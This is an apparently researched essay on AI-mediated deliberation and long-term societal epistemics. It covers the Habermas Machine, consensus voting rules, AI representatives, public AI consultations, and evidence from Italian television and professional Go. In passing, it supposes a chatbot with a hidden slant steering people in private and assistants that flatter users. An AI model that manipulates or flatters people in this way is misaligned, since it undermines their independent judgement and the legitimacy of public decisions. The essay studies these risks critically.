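According to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a typical citizens' assembly has 50 to 200 members and even well-funded deliberative polls have only a few hundred, because both need facilitators, venues and pay for participants. In a country of 60 million people, an assembly of 150 gives each resident one chance in 400,000 of taking part.

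Fishkin describes a three-way tension between participation, equality and quality. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a large vote includes many people and counts them equally, but they may not have thought much about the issue. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised interests can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives its members an equal say and time to think, but leaves everyone else out. A decision about superintelligence needs all three, because it would bind everyone and few people have considered it closely.

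### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI mediator drafts group statements from what participants say, then revises them in response to the participants' criticism. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, in which participants never talk to each other directly. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, after experiments with 5,734 people.

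1. About five people each write a short private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. Another model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs this simulated election several times, until it has four winning statements.
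5. The participants rank the four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant writes a criticism of that statement, and the system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the original winner.

The round takes about 15 minutes. An ordinary chatbot would write a summary without predicting how each person would react to it. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election increased people's endorsement the most.

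### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. But the human mediators were not professionals, and they wrote their statements without hearing any criticism, so we don't know how the machine compares with a skilled facilitator.

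The machine also left groups less divided. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to a 70–30 split becoming 74–26. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%.

Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer to agreement. But they did not discuss the issue, so the comparison cannot show that an AI mediator works better than conversation. In rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement, their views converged similarly, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, human or AI.

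Minorities kept some influence. On issues where a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had about 29% of the weight in the first statements. That rose to 36% in the revised statements, probably because the machine's revisions took account of the minority's criticisms.

In spring 2023, a representative sample of 200 British residents used the machine in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people's views moved.

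These sessions left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly hears, and the machine does not check facts. The experiments measured agreement, which does not show that a statement is true. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that a company had tested its system for deception, the machine could include this belief in a statement that all five would endorse.

### From five people to thousands

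People can mediate well in a group of five, but nobody can read a thousand opinions and quickly draft a fair compromise. AI could do most to ease the three-way tension in groups that large, but its work is also hardest to check there, because few people would read a thousand opinions to find out whether the summary had invented or dropped something. Tessler and colleagues also warn in their 2026 paper that a system that seeks endorsement from a very large group might produce bland statements.

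One proposal is to merge opinions in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. An AI mediator would then look for common ground within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage.

Rare but important points could be lost before the final statement. Suppose ten of the thousand people notice a flaw in a plan for controlling superintelligence, and each sits in a different cluster. If each mention has an independent 30% chance of surviving each of the three stages, the flaw has only about a 24% chance of appearing in the final statement, but a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of the 100 table statements. An assembly using this method would need people to read the table statements as well as the final one.

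Evidence on AI summaries suggests such losses are likely. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. Their summaries systematically under-represented minority views and changed with the order in which the models received the opinions. The Habermas Machine represented minority views better, but it was trained for mediation and worked with only five people at a time.

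Other AI systems could not reliably catch these failures. General-purpose models' ratings of the summaries correlated with people's ratings at less than 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A small model trained on human ratings reached about 0.48, still too low to replace human checks.

### Should deliberation aim at agreement?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. One critic, Volpe, argues that optimising for consensus conflicts with Habermas's own view of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not as a goal to organise discussion around.

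A statement that everyone endorses can hide the disagreement that matters most. Suppose 60% of a citizens' panel wants to license a superintelligent system and 40% wants a ban. All might endorse "Development should go ahead only with strong safeguards", even though the majority thinks such safeguards exist and the minority thinks they don't. A minister could then cite unanimous support for a licence that 40% of the panel opposes.

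Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree. The machine's statements can therefore include disagreement, but its method favors statements that people endorse, and people often endorse vague wording. Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and that participants be able to challenge any clause and trace it to the comments behind it. Nobody has yet tested that design as a whole.

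Other tools avoid the problem by producing more than one statement. On Polis, an open-source website, people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for personal attacks. Software then groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that divide the groups and those with support in every group. Taiwan's government used Polis in a 2015 consultation on the taxi service Uber and later adopted rules that drew on the points of agreement.

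Polis can handle thousands of people, but most of them only vote. A voter may disagree with "We should ban superintelligence" because they think a ban goes too far or would be impossible to enforce, and the vote does not record the reason.

In generative social choice, people write their views freely, and a language model drafts statements from what they write and predicts how well each statement would satisfy each person. A voting method then selects a short list in which every large enough group with shared views gets a statement it can support. Sara Fish and colleagues tried this in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) with a question about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 people who read the resulting list of five statements, 93 felt that it mostly or perfectly captured their opinion.

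Five clear positions, with an estimate of the support for each, might be more useful for a decision about superintelligence than one agreed paragraph. But someone would still have to choose between them, and agreement may be necessary when countries have to sign the same treaty.

### Who sets the rules

Palomo Hernández, another critic Zaghouani summarises, argues that the technical choices in such a system are political. Its designers decide what counts as success, which people's preferences the models learn from, and how to combine those preferences. Participants may not realise that a different voting rule would have produced a different result.

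The Habermas Machine chooses a group's statement using the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and generally favours the majority. If six people in ten rank a statement first, it wins, even if the other four rank it last. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the minority influence found in 2024 was an average across many groups, and they propose a rule that guarantees minority influence in every group.

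Their rule uses the proportional veto core, an idea from the 1980s that roughly lets any group block a share of the options proportional to the group's size. If 30% of participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a particular one, that statement cannot win.

For example, suppose ten people vote by veto on 100 possible statements. Each person in turn strikes out the nine remaining statements they like least. This leaves ten, any of which can serve as the group's statement. If four people share the same thirty least favourite statements, their 36 strikes are enough to remove all thirty, whatever the other six want.

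A language model can produce endless statements, so nobody could rank them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore define the guarantee with a margin of error, ε. A group T out of n people can block a statement if they all prefer to it a set of alternatives that makes up more than

1 − |T|/n + ε

of what the model would write. They prove that a random sample of statements and voters is enough to find an acceptable statement with high probability, and that the necessary sample grows roughly with 1/ε². Halving the margin of error therefore takes about four times as many samples.

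In simulations with preferences written by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable minority would have blocked. Models that simply wrote a common-ground statement often did well, but did significantly worse when researchers had not tuned them to the population. Nobody has yet shown that real minorities would find the results fairer.

The guarantee also depends on which statements the model tends to write. If 95 of 100 drafts support building superintelligence in some form, opponents can strike out the drafts they like least and still end up with a statement in favour. Whoever picks the model therefore has power that no voting rule can remove. Tessler and colleagues argue that the public can at least inspect and change an explicit voting rule, which is harder to do with a human chair's instincts. That is a good argument for the rule, but few participants could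 inspect the models that write the drafts and predict the votes.

Who designs a mediator also matters. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and Google also develops frontier AI. If the public used a mediator to help decide whether to let Google build superintelligence, an independent body would have to run it.

### AI as a participant

Mediators leave the arguing to people, but some researchers want AI to take part in the debate. Enríquez and colleagues oppose this, arguing that people must deliberate themselves to change their preferences, understand opponents and justify themselves to each other. They would use AI to summarise, translate and moderate, but keep it at a distance from formal decisions. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

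This objection is partly about fairness. Deliberation is a way for people to justify a decision to others who must live with it. A chatbot will not lose a job or pay a tax because of the outcome, so its agreement does not make a law more legitimate. The objection is much weaker against an AI system that supplies a fact or points out a gap in an argument, because people can judge these contributions on their merits.

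Some evidence suggests that AI can help dissenters by joining a discussion. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups made business decisions. When an AI system posted its own counterarguments to the emerging majority view, people in the minority felt less isolated. In another version, the system reworded the minority's private messages and posted them as its own. The majority discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the people who had written them felt ignored. An AI system that protects dissenters by hiding their identity may therefore make others less likely to listen to their views.

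### AI representatives

An AI representative is an agent that interviews a person and then speaks for them in a discussion. An AI mediator still needs people to write, read and criticise, so they can take part only as much as their time allows. A representative could join a hundred discussions while the person it represents is at work. It might also take part in confidential discussions, such as a review of a company's security measures.

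Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested AI representatives on questions of AI safety in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They began with 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. Language models played both the representatives and the people they represented, and another model drafted the policy after each round. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

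A human assembly that agreed so quickly on a new and contested question would arouse suspicion. The researchers found that the simulated people were easily satisfied by policies written in ordinary prose, perhaps because the policies were general enough to please everyone. The agents may also have drifted towards their model's positions, as may have happened in the lock-in simulation. Easy agreement among such representatives is poor evidence that the people they speak for would agree.

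In 5,947 further simulated discussions, agents had the harder task of agreeing how to divide a budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their data. A representative had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Speaking later also increased its influence, but using more analytical arguments made no significant difference.

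Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those on the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. If everyone had to buy their own representative, people with better models or instructions could get more of what they wanted. An organiser could require everyone to use the same model, but all the representatives would then share its blind spots.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion themselves, sent a representative, and gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

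| How people took part | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Speaking for themselves | 7.6 |
| Sending an AI representative | 6.9 |
| Giving their views to a single AI | 6.1 |

On this scale, representatives scored about halfway between the single AI and speaking for oneself. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, they scored 68% of the way from the single AI to speaking for oneself. People rated the representatives and speaking for themselves as about equally fair. But even those who spoke for themselves spoke with four AI agents and no other people, so the experiment provides little evidence about how representatives compare with a real assembly. When asked to imagine a discussion among people, participants were evenly split between preferring that and preferring a representative.

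Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part in person and 13.9 when an AI representative took part for them. The difference is small, but it suggests that people who stay away could miss reasons to reconsider if they never hear the other side. Some participants also felt powerless, including one whose agent had been "steamrolled". 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system.

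Habermolt, a public website where AI representatives deliberate, gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions without asking the user. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* on 140 discussions with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

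The extra similarity was just as high among agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. Agents with longer notes were no more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the models were producing default opinions where they should have used the information they had about the user. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may hold more unusual views.

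Users can correct what an agent has written for them, and the site emails them each week about an action to review. Of 91 users with agents hosted by the site, only eight had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Voters can notice and replace a bad member of parliament, but if users don't check their agents, thousands of private agents could misrepresent their owners in the same way without anyone noticing.

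Habermolt also found a trade-off between statements that agents recognised as their own and statements a government could act on. The site's usual method produced the statements agents most recognised as their own, but these mostly stated general principles. A model told to be specific wrote the most practical statements, but agents were less likely to accept them. On superintelligence, "AI must remain under human control" would probably win wide support, while a statement specifying the inspector, the tests and the power to stop a project would be more useful but harder to agree on.

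### Who would take part

AI could make deliberation cheaper, but also less representative if some people refused to join. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment on this risk with 1,850 people in Germany. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks in running a discussion, three done by AI and three by people, and rated their interest in taking part.

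Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and ratings of deliberation quality were 0.29 points lower. These differences are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People were wary of using AI to summarise content and combine opinions, which are the tasks AI mediators perform. They minded it much less for checking facts.

The variation in reluctance between people matters more than the average. People who saw large benefits in AI or small risks showed little or no reluctance. For each point that someone rated the risks of AI above average, their interest fell by a further 0.13. An AI-run assembly on superintelligence might therefore attract too few of the people most worried about it. Even if the organisers corrected for age and education, the panel could still favour building superintelligence.

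The respondents had only read descriptions, and people who try such tools may come to like them, as many participants did in the DeepMind experiments. Attitudes could also change a lot by the 2040s. Until then, organisers could offer a version run by people, and select members partly by their views on AI so that sceptics are fairly represented.

Some governments have adopted online deliberation platforms. Washington, D.C.'s technology office deployed one called Deliberation.io in 2025, according to Anthis and colleagues. Enríquez and colleagues describe it as one of several websites designed to support reasoning, with features such as limits on how often people can comment and displays of how opinion is distributed. But a city can collect thousands of comments this way and ignore them, so the number of users is a poor measure of success.

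### Public deliberations about AI

Several organisations have asked members of the public to deliberate about AI itself. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a non-binding deliberative poll on generative AI with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which uses data from the event, explains that the platform randomly assigned participants to online rooms, typically of 5 to 12 people. They took part in up to four discussions and drafted questions for panels of experts.

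In the same year, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

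Governments have tried smaller versions. In early 2024 Belgium, then holding the presidency of the EU Council, brought together 60 citizens for three weekends to make recommendations on AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act, so the panel came too late to shape it. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly of about 450 people on AI and false information, including scam advertisements with faked celebrities. The assembly backed stronger duties for platforms, and that July parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who places advertisements. Scams were already a political problem, so the law might have passed without the assembly.

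These cases show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy in an organised way and that their views sometimes have an effect. But they are a weak guide to superintelligence, because adding one principle to a chatbot's rules costs a company little, while not building its most ambitious system could cost it a fortune. All four exercises were advisory. An assembly on superintelligence would need a commitment in advance from those with the power to act, who could otherwise accept its advice only when it suited them.

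### Shared models and lost practice

These tools depend on the same few language models that may already be narrowing what people read. An AI mediator need not make this worse, because people supply the opinions and can reject its drafts. But it can't restore a variety of opinion that they have lost. If 60 of 101 people took their view of a safety test from one AI adviser, a mediator that weighed everyone equally would report that view as the majority's. Participants might then take the report as independent confirmation of what the adviser had told them.

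The timing of AI's involvement could therefore matter as much as its quality. An assembly could have members write down their first views before consulting any AI system, then hear from human experts who disagree, and only then use a mediator. It could also run two mediators from different developers and look for points that appear in only one result. Since different models make quite different claims, this might recover some of what each leaves out, though not what both omit.

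People could also lose the ability to work out what an opponent means, or to find words that both sides can accept, if a machine always did it for them. They still write and criticise when they use a mediator, but may do neither when a representative deliberates for them. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people got better or worse at deliberating without help.

AI could instead give people more practice. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot, which was told to stay neutral, asked what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched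 an unrelated video.

The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. It may reflect better reasons, more respect for counterarguments and more effort to find agreement.

The AI model that guided people's reflection also scored the discussions. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and had people check 108 messages, but it might still have given higher scores to a style of argument it had encouraged. People who used the chatbot tended to change their minds before the group met, while the others did so during the discussion. A chatbot with a hidden slant could therefore influence people in private, where no other group member would notice.

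*Agora* (2026) describes a system designed to teach people this skill by having them find consensus among AI characters that draw on what real people have said. The crucial test is whether they can later do the same with real opponents. Researchers could give some groups AI help for a year, give others none, and then ask all of them to settle a new dispute without AI. If the groups that had used AI did worse, societies would have reason to keep some assemblies free of it.

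## How effects compound or correct themselves over decades

Most experiments on AI-mediated information last between a few minutes and a few months. Over twenty years, whether a small effect compounds or fades can matter more than its initial size.

Suppose one country's public reasons slightly better than another's. Each year, better reasoning adds 10% to the lead by improving the country's tools and institutions, while the other country removes 5% by copying what works. After twenty years the lead is about 2.7 times as large. If copying removes 15% a year instead, about a third of the lead is left. Nobody has measured the real rates, and AI could change both.

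### Why good and bad reasoning may each reinforce themselves

Forethought argues that people who reason well can tell which new tools would help them, and that those tools then improve their reasoning further. Bad reasoning can also sustain itself, because people who reason badly can't tell good tools from bad ones, and anyone who profits from their confusion has a reason to maintain it. Forethought's examples include the Scientific Revolution and cults that cut members off from relatives who ask questions. These examples show that such loops exist, but we remember them because they lasted, so they can't show how often bad reasoning corrects itself.

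AI adds feedback loops of its own. New models train partly on what earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one to the next, as in the lock-in hypothesis. Early systems also shape what people expect. Someone used to a flattering assistant may find a candid one rude, which would give companies little reason to build candid ones.

Much of the decline Forethought fears would not require ill intent. Technology might change the world faster than people could follow, even with AI's help. Catchy claims could spread at machine speed and crowd out true ones, and convincing but wrong text could build up in subjects where claims are hard to check. Fear of rapid change could make it harder for people to think clearly. People might keep trusting the first popular tool for judging claims long after better ones appeared. They could also withdraw into separate streams of AI-filtered information and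 rarely encounter outside views.

Besides trying to persuade people, a government or company could deliberately bury the public in readable but distracting reports, or discredit the institutions that help people see what is going on. AI could also monitor private messages far more closely than human censors can, and people who fear punishment may stop voicing doubts about a state project. Some of the damage could come from ordinary self-interest, as when a company trains a model to raise profits without considering how that slants the model's answers.

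Two forces have limited such spirals in the past. First, distorting what a whole society believes takes many willing helpers, and heavy distortion provokes opposition. Second, people adapt, for instance by abandoning a source that deceived them and finding new ways to check claims. Forethought thinks AI weakens both forces, because it can replace the helpers and may change what people see faster than they can adapt. Forethought therefore thinks there is a fair chance that societies will reason either much better or much worse than they ever have.

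The point about speed is weaker if superintelligence arrives late, because twenty years is long enough to pass laws, rewrite school courses and abandon a bad product. Forethought's earlier essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* also presents self-reinforcing decline as plausible, not established.

Forethought wants developers to build tools that start the upward loop. Software could trace any claim to its source, mark misleading passages on any web page, highlight loaded language, and show how often a politician or company had been right before. Other tools would supply forecasts on demand or warn people before they did something they would probably regret. Some of these tools favour honest people by design. A trail of sources is hard to fake, and politicians who use subtler language to avoid being highlighted still have to give up their crudest tricks.

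Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that once AI does more of the research and development, anyone willing to devote enough computing power could build strong epistemic tools quickly. A society that had fallen behind might then catch up fast, but only if people wanted the tools. One reader replied that motivation may be most of the task, because people who feel threatened often believe whatever binds them to their allies.

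Laboratory experiments show that people can pass on both an AI system's errors and its discoveries. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people's judgements leaned one way 53% of the time, and an AI system trained on those judgements leaned the same way 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the system drifted from 50% to 61%, whereas a chain of only people did not amplify the bias. In another experiment, AI agents in the first generation of players introduced a useful strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone, and it survived through four later generations without any AI. However, these experiments compress a "generation" into a short session.

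### Culture with less human input

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Stories, customs and beliefs could spread only through human minds, which somewhat limited how much they could harm the people who held them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, ideas can spread because they suit AI systems or the companies that run them. For example, a reassuring account of why superintelligence is safe might become standard because models reproduce it easily, even though no group of people had examined it and found it convincing.

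This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies might replace writers and editors because AI is cheaper, and the resulting culture might make further replacement seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce each other.

According to research that Youngblood and colleagues cite, AI-assisted books rose from almost none of the new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025, while the number of new releases on Amazon roughly tripled. Average quality fell, but the additional books included enough decent ones to raise the estimated value to readers by about 7%. Readers still chose which books to buy, so people kept much of their influence over what succeeded. They would lose more of that influence if AI assistants chose for them.

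Human choice does not guarantee variety. On Artbreeder, a website where people remix AI-generated pictures, users tended to pick simpler and less novel images across 130,882 chains of remixes. The argument about disempowerment is therefore strongest where AI systems both produce ideas and decide which ones people see, and where people cannot easily opt out.

### Italian television, thirty years on

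Few studies have followed a new medium's political effects for decades. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) did so for Mediaset, the commercial network Silvio Berlusconi built in Italy in the early 1980s. In 1985 a good signal reached about half the population, and by the end of 1990 the network covered 98%. About 90% of its airtime went to light entertainment and films, and it had no newscasts until 1991. Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, only in December 1993.

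Towns with good reception might have voted differently anyway, for instance because they were closer to cities. Durante and colleagues therefore calculated the signal each town would have received without hills in the way, and compared it with the signal that actually got through. Two neighbouring towns might be equally far from a transmitter, but a ridge might block the signal to one of them. The researchers compared towns only within small areas and adjusted for terrain, income and schooling. They found no significant link between the remaining differences in signal and votes for the main parties from 1976 to 1992.

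In Italian towns, a Mediaset television signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in every election up to 2008. It vanished in 2013, but towns with a stronger 1985 signal gave about 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with quite different policies. These effects came from roughly three extra years of access, since nearly everyone had Mediaset by 1990. By contrast, most of the effect of a single conversation with AI disappears within ten months.

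In surveys, the effect was concentrated among people who were under 10 or at least 55 in 1985. Support for Forza Italia rose by 7.8 percentage points in the younger group and 9.8 points in the older group, with no significant change among those in between. The older viewers had grown attached to the channels. Once Mediaset began offering news, which favoured Berlusconi, they were about 17 points more likely to use it as their main news source. Those exposed as children scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on a numeracy test in 2012 and were 15 points less likely to take an interest in politics.

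The numbers for each age group are probably too high, because the effect on voting across all ages is almost 3 points in the surveys, more than three times the effect in the election results. The 2012 skills survey covered only 4,598 adults of all ages, and its result for literacy could be due to chance. Durante and colleagues also had test scores for 1.36 million military conscripts. Early exposure lowered those scores by 0.02 to 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 7, though it raised the share who scored too low to serve by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. So the evidence for a lasting effect on votes is good, but the damage to most people's skills may have been small.

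Studies of television in the United States and Norway disagree about its effect on children. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?*, by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, found that an extra year of television before school slightly raised American test scores, by about 0.02 standard deviations. The gains were largest among children whose families mainly spoke a language other than English or whose mothers had little schooling. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) found that commercial cable television in Norway lowered boys' cognitive ability and high school graduation rates, perhaps most among boys from educated families.

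These results are consistent if television's effect depends on what it replaces. A child who would otherwise hear little English may learn from watching, while one who would otherwise read may learn less. AI could similarly help a child who has never had a tutor but hinder one who uses it to avoid homework.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and by 2017 players had access to programs stronger than any person.

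*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To measure the quality of the first 60 moves in each game, it uses KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply.

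Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement, because the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that stage 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence.

Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AI, the first new move in a game averaged 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, so new moves were still no better than familiar ones, despite the study's title. Familiar moves also improved by about 0.6 points, so exploration can explain only part of the gain. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but the timing makes a coincidence unlikely.

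Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) extend the record to 2026 in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They measured how much fights in different parts of the board depend on each other by adding a random stone to a position and using KataGo to estimate which areas would change hands together. This "tension" was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising after 2008 as weaker Go programs improved, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level.

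Go players have thus kept a more complex style for a decade, although the change began before AlphaGo. More tension in a game does not imply more skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games and random moves produce even more. Professionals also still make more mistakes as unresolved fights build up.

Longer records make AI look less important to the variety of play in go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) draws on more than four centuries of them. According to Youngblood and colleagues' summary, superhuman AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. Openings were most varied in the early 1980s, then became more alike as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Someone who began measuring in 2015 could easily have blamed AI for a decline in variety that was already under way.

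AI may have made online chess players more alike in how they play, which can happen even as they get better at the game. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the openings played across a whole platform became less varied as players gained more experience with AI analysis.

### What television and Go leave out

| | Italian television | Go programs | AI-mediated information |
|---|---|---|---|
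| Answers back | No | Rates any move, without explaining it in words | Yes |
| Adapts to the person | No | Adapts to the position on the board | Often |
| Clear test of who was right | No | Yes, the result of the game | Only on some questions |
| People later have to perform without it | No | Yes, in tournaments | Rarely |

Mediaset's older viewers first watched for the entertainment and later got their politics from the same channels. People may likewise adopt an AI assistant for recipes and spreadsheets, then turn to it when superintelligence becomes the main news. But assistants give each person a different answer, whereas television showed everyone in a region the same programmes, which neighbours could discuss and critics could review. Assistants can also correct a child's arithmetic or explain a treaty repeatedly, so their effect on skill could be much better than television's, or worse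 if they do the child's work.

Go players learn from programs far better than themselves. They find out within hours whether an idea borrowed from a program worked, whereas voters may never learn whether advice about superintelligence was sound. Professionals also have a reason to understand the program's moves instead of merely copying them, because they can't use it during tournaments. Such rules are not enough for everyone, since the Chinese students who used AI for homework also faced exams without it and their scores still fell. Professional players may be more motivated to learn because they have built their lives around the game.

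Go is therefore close to a best case. Engineers who test safety methods on real systems may be in a similar position, because they quickly learn from a failed test that they were wrong. Voters judging a promise about a system that nobody has built are more like the television audience, except that they can ask questions.

### A generation that has never worked without AI

People who adopt AI as adults have skills to fall back on. An editor who has checked sources for twenty years knows roughly how long a check takes and what a weak source looks like. That editor may get out of practice, but people usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it. Someone who has always had AI may never have learned to check sources, and their idea of a good check may come from the assistant.

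Generational turnover can also make an effect on elections last after the people who first showed it have changed their opinions. In Italy, people who were children in 1985 reached voting age as the oldest viewers died, so the affected share of the electorate stayed about the same. Turnover also made the loss of rare knowledge grow in Peterson's simulation.

The Italian results do not prove that adults are safe. Children and older people also watched the most television, so the groups in between may have escaped its effects because they were at work. But working-age adults may be among the heaviest users of AI. Young people could have an advantage, because they may learn an assistant's faults as thoroughly as earlier generations learned which newspapers to distrust.

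Most of the generational change would come after 2045. If a country's adults were spread evenly between 18 and 85 in 2045, only about 15% would have started school after ChatGPT appeared. But about half the workforce would have started work after chatbots became available. Ministers and heads of agencies would mostly be older, while many of the staff drafting their briefings would have used AI since school.

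Go could soon provide an early test. A child who started playing at six in 2017 is now fifteen, an age when some players are already professionals. Researchers could compare such players with those who learned before AI, assessing both groups at the same age and in positions unlike the programs' usual openings.

### Measurements to begin now

Effects on children may show within about a decade. The Italian conscripts were aged 7 to 12 in 1985 and took their tests at about 18, so their lower scores appeared six to eleven years later, long before anyone looked for them. Similar measurements begun in 2027 could give a first answer between 2033 and 2038.

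| What to measure | Sign of decline | Sign of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| How well 18-year-olds judge new public claims without AI | Each year's group scores lower | Scores rise while AI use stays high |
| How long a corrected error survives in AI answers and public belief | The time lengthens | The time shortens |
| How many claims in AI answers trace back to recent original investigation | The share falls | The share rises |
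| Whether weaker reasoners choose worse assistants | The gap in reasoning widens | Weaker reasoners switch and catch up |

Testing a new group of 18-year-olds each year would separate generational change from ageing. About 1,600 people a year would usually be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two years. Researchers should also let a second random group answer the same questions with AI. If scores with AI rise while scores without it fall, society has become more dependent on AI but not necessarily worse at finding the truth.

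The most direct test of whether societies still correct their errors would be how long withdrawn claims keep circulating. Each year, researchers could pick 200 claims that scientists or newspapers had publicly withdrawn and check every month how many AI assistants and survey respondents still repeated them. Measuring how much original investigation is still being done would give early warning of knowledge collapse, because that work could dwindle while the assistants' answers still looked good.

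The study in the last row would test Forethought's central claim. Researchers would follow the same few thousand people for years, recording how well they reason and how accurate their assistants are. If good reasoners move to better assistants and then pull further ahead, the loop exists. If most people use whatever comes with their phone, the quality of the default matters far more than people's ability to choose.

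All of these need a baseline that includes earlier trends. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the share of US adults at or below the lowest literacy level rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Chatbots were still new in 2023, so a further fall in literacy would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Companies could help by recording when each AI feature reached each region. Where the order of release had little to do with local conditions, researchers could compare early and late regions, much as Durante and colleagues compared Italian towns.

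Researchers will also need to know what AI systems told people. Durante and colleagues could reconstruct 1980s television from listings in an old newspaper, but nobody publishes listings of chatbot answers, and companies retire their models. An independent archive could put the same thousand questions to the leading assistants every month, in several languages, and store the replies.

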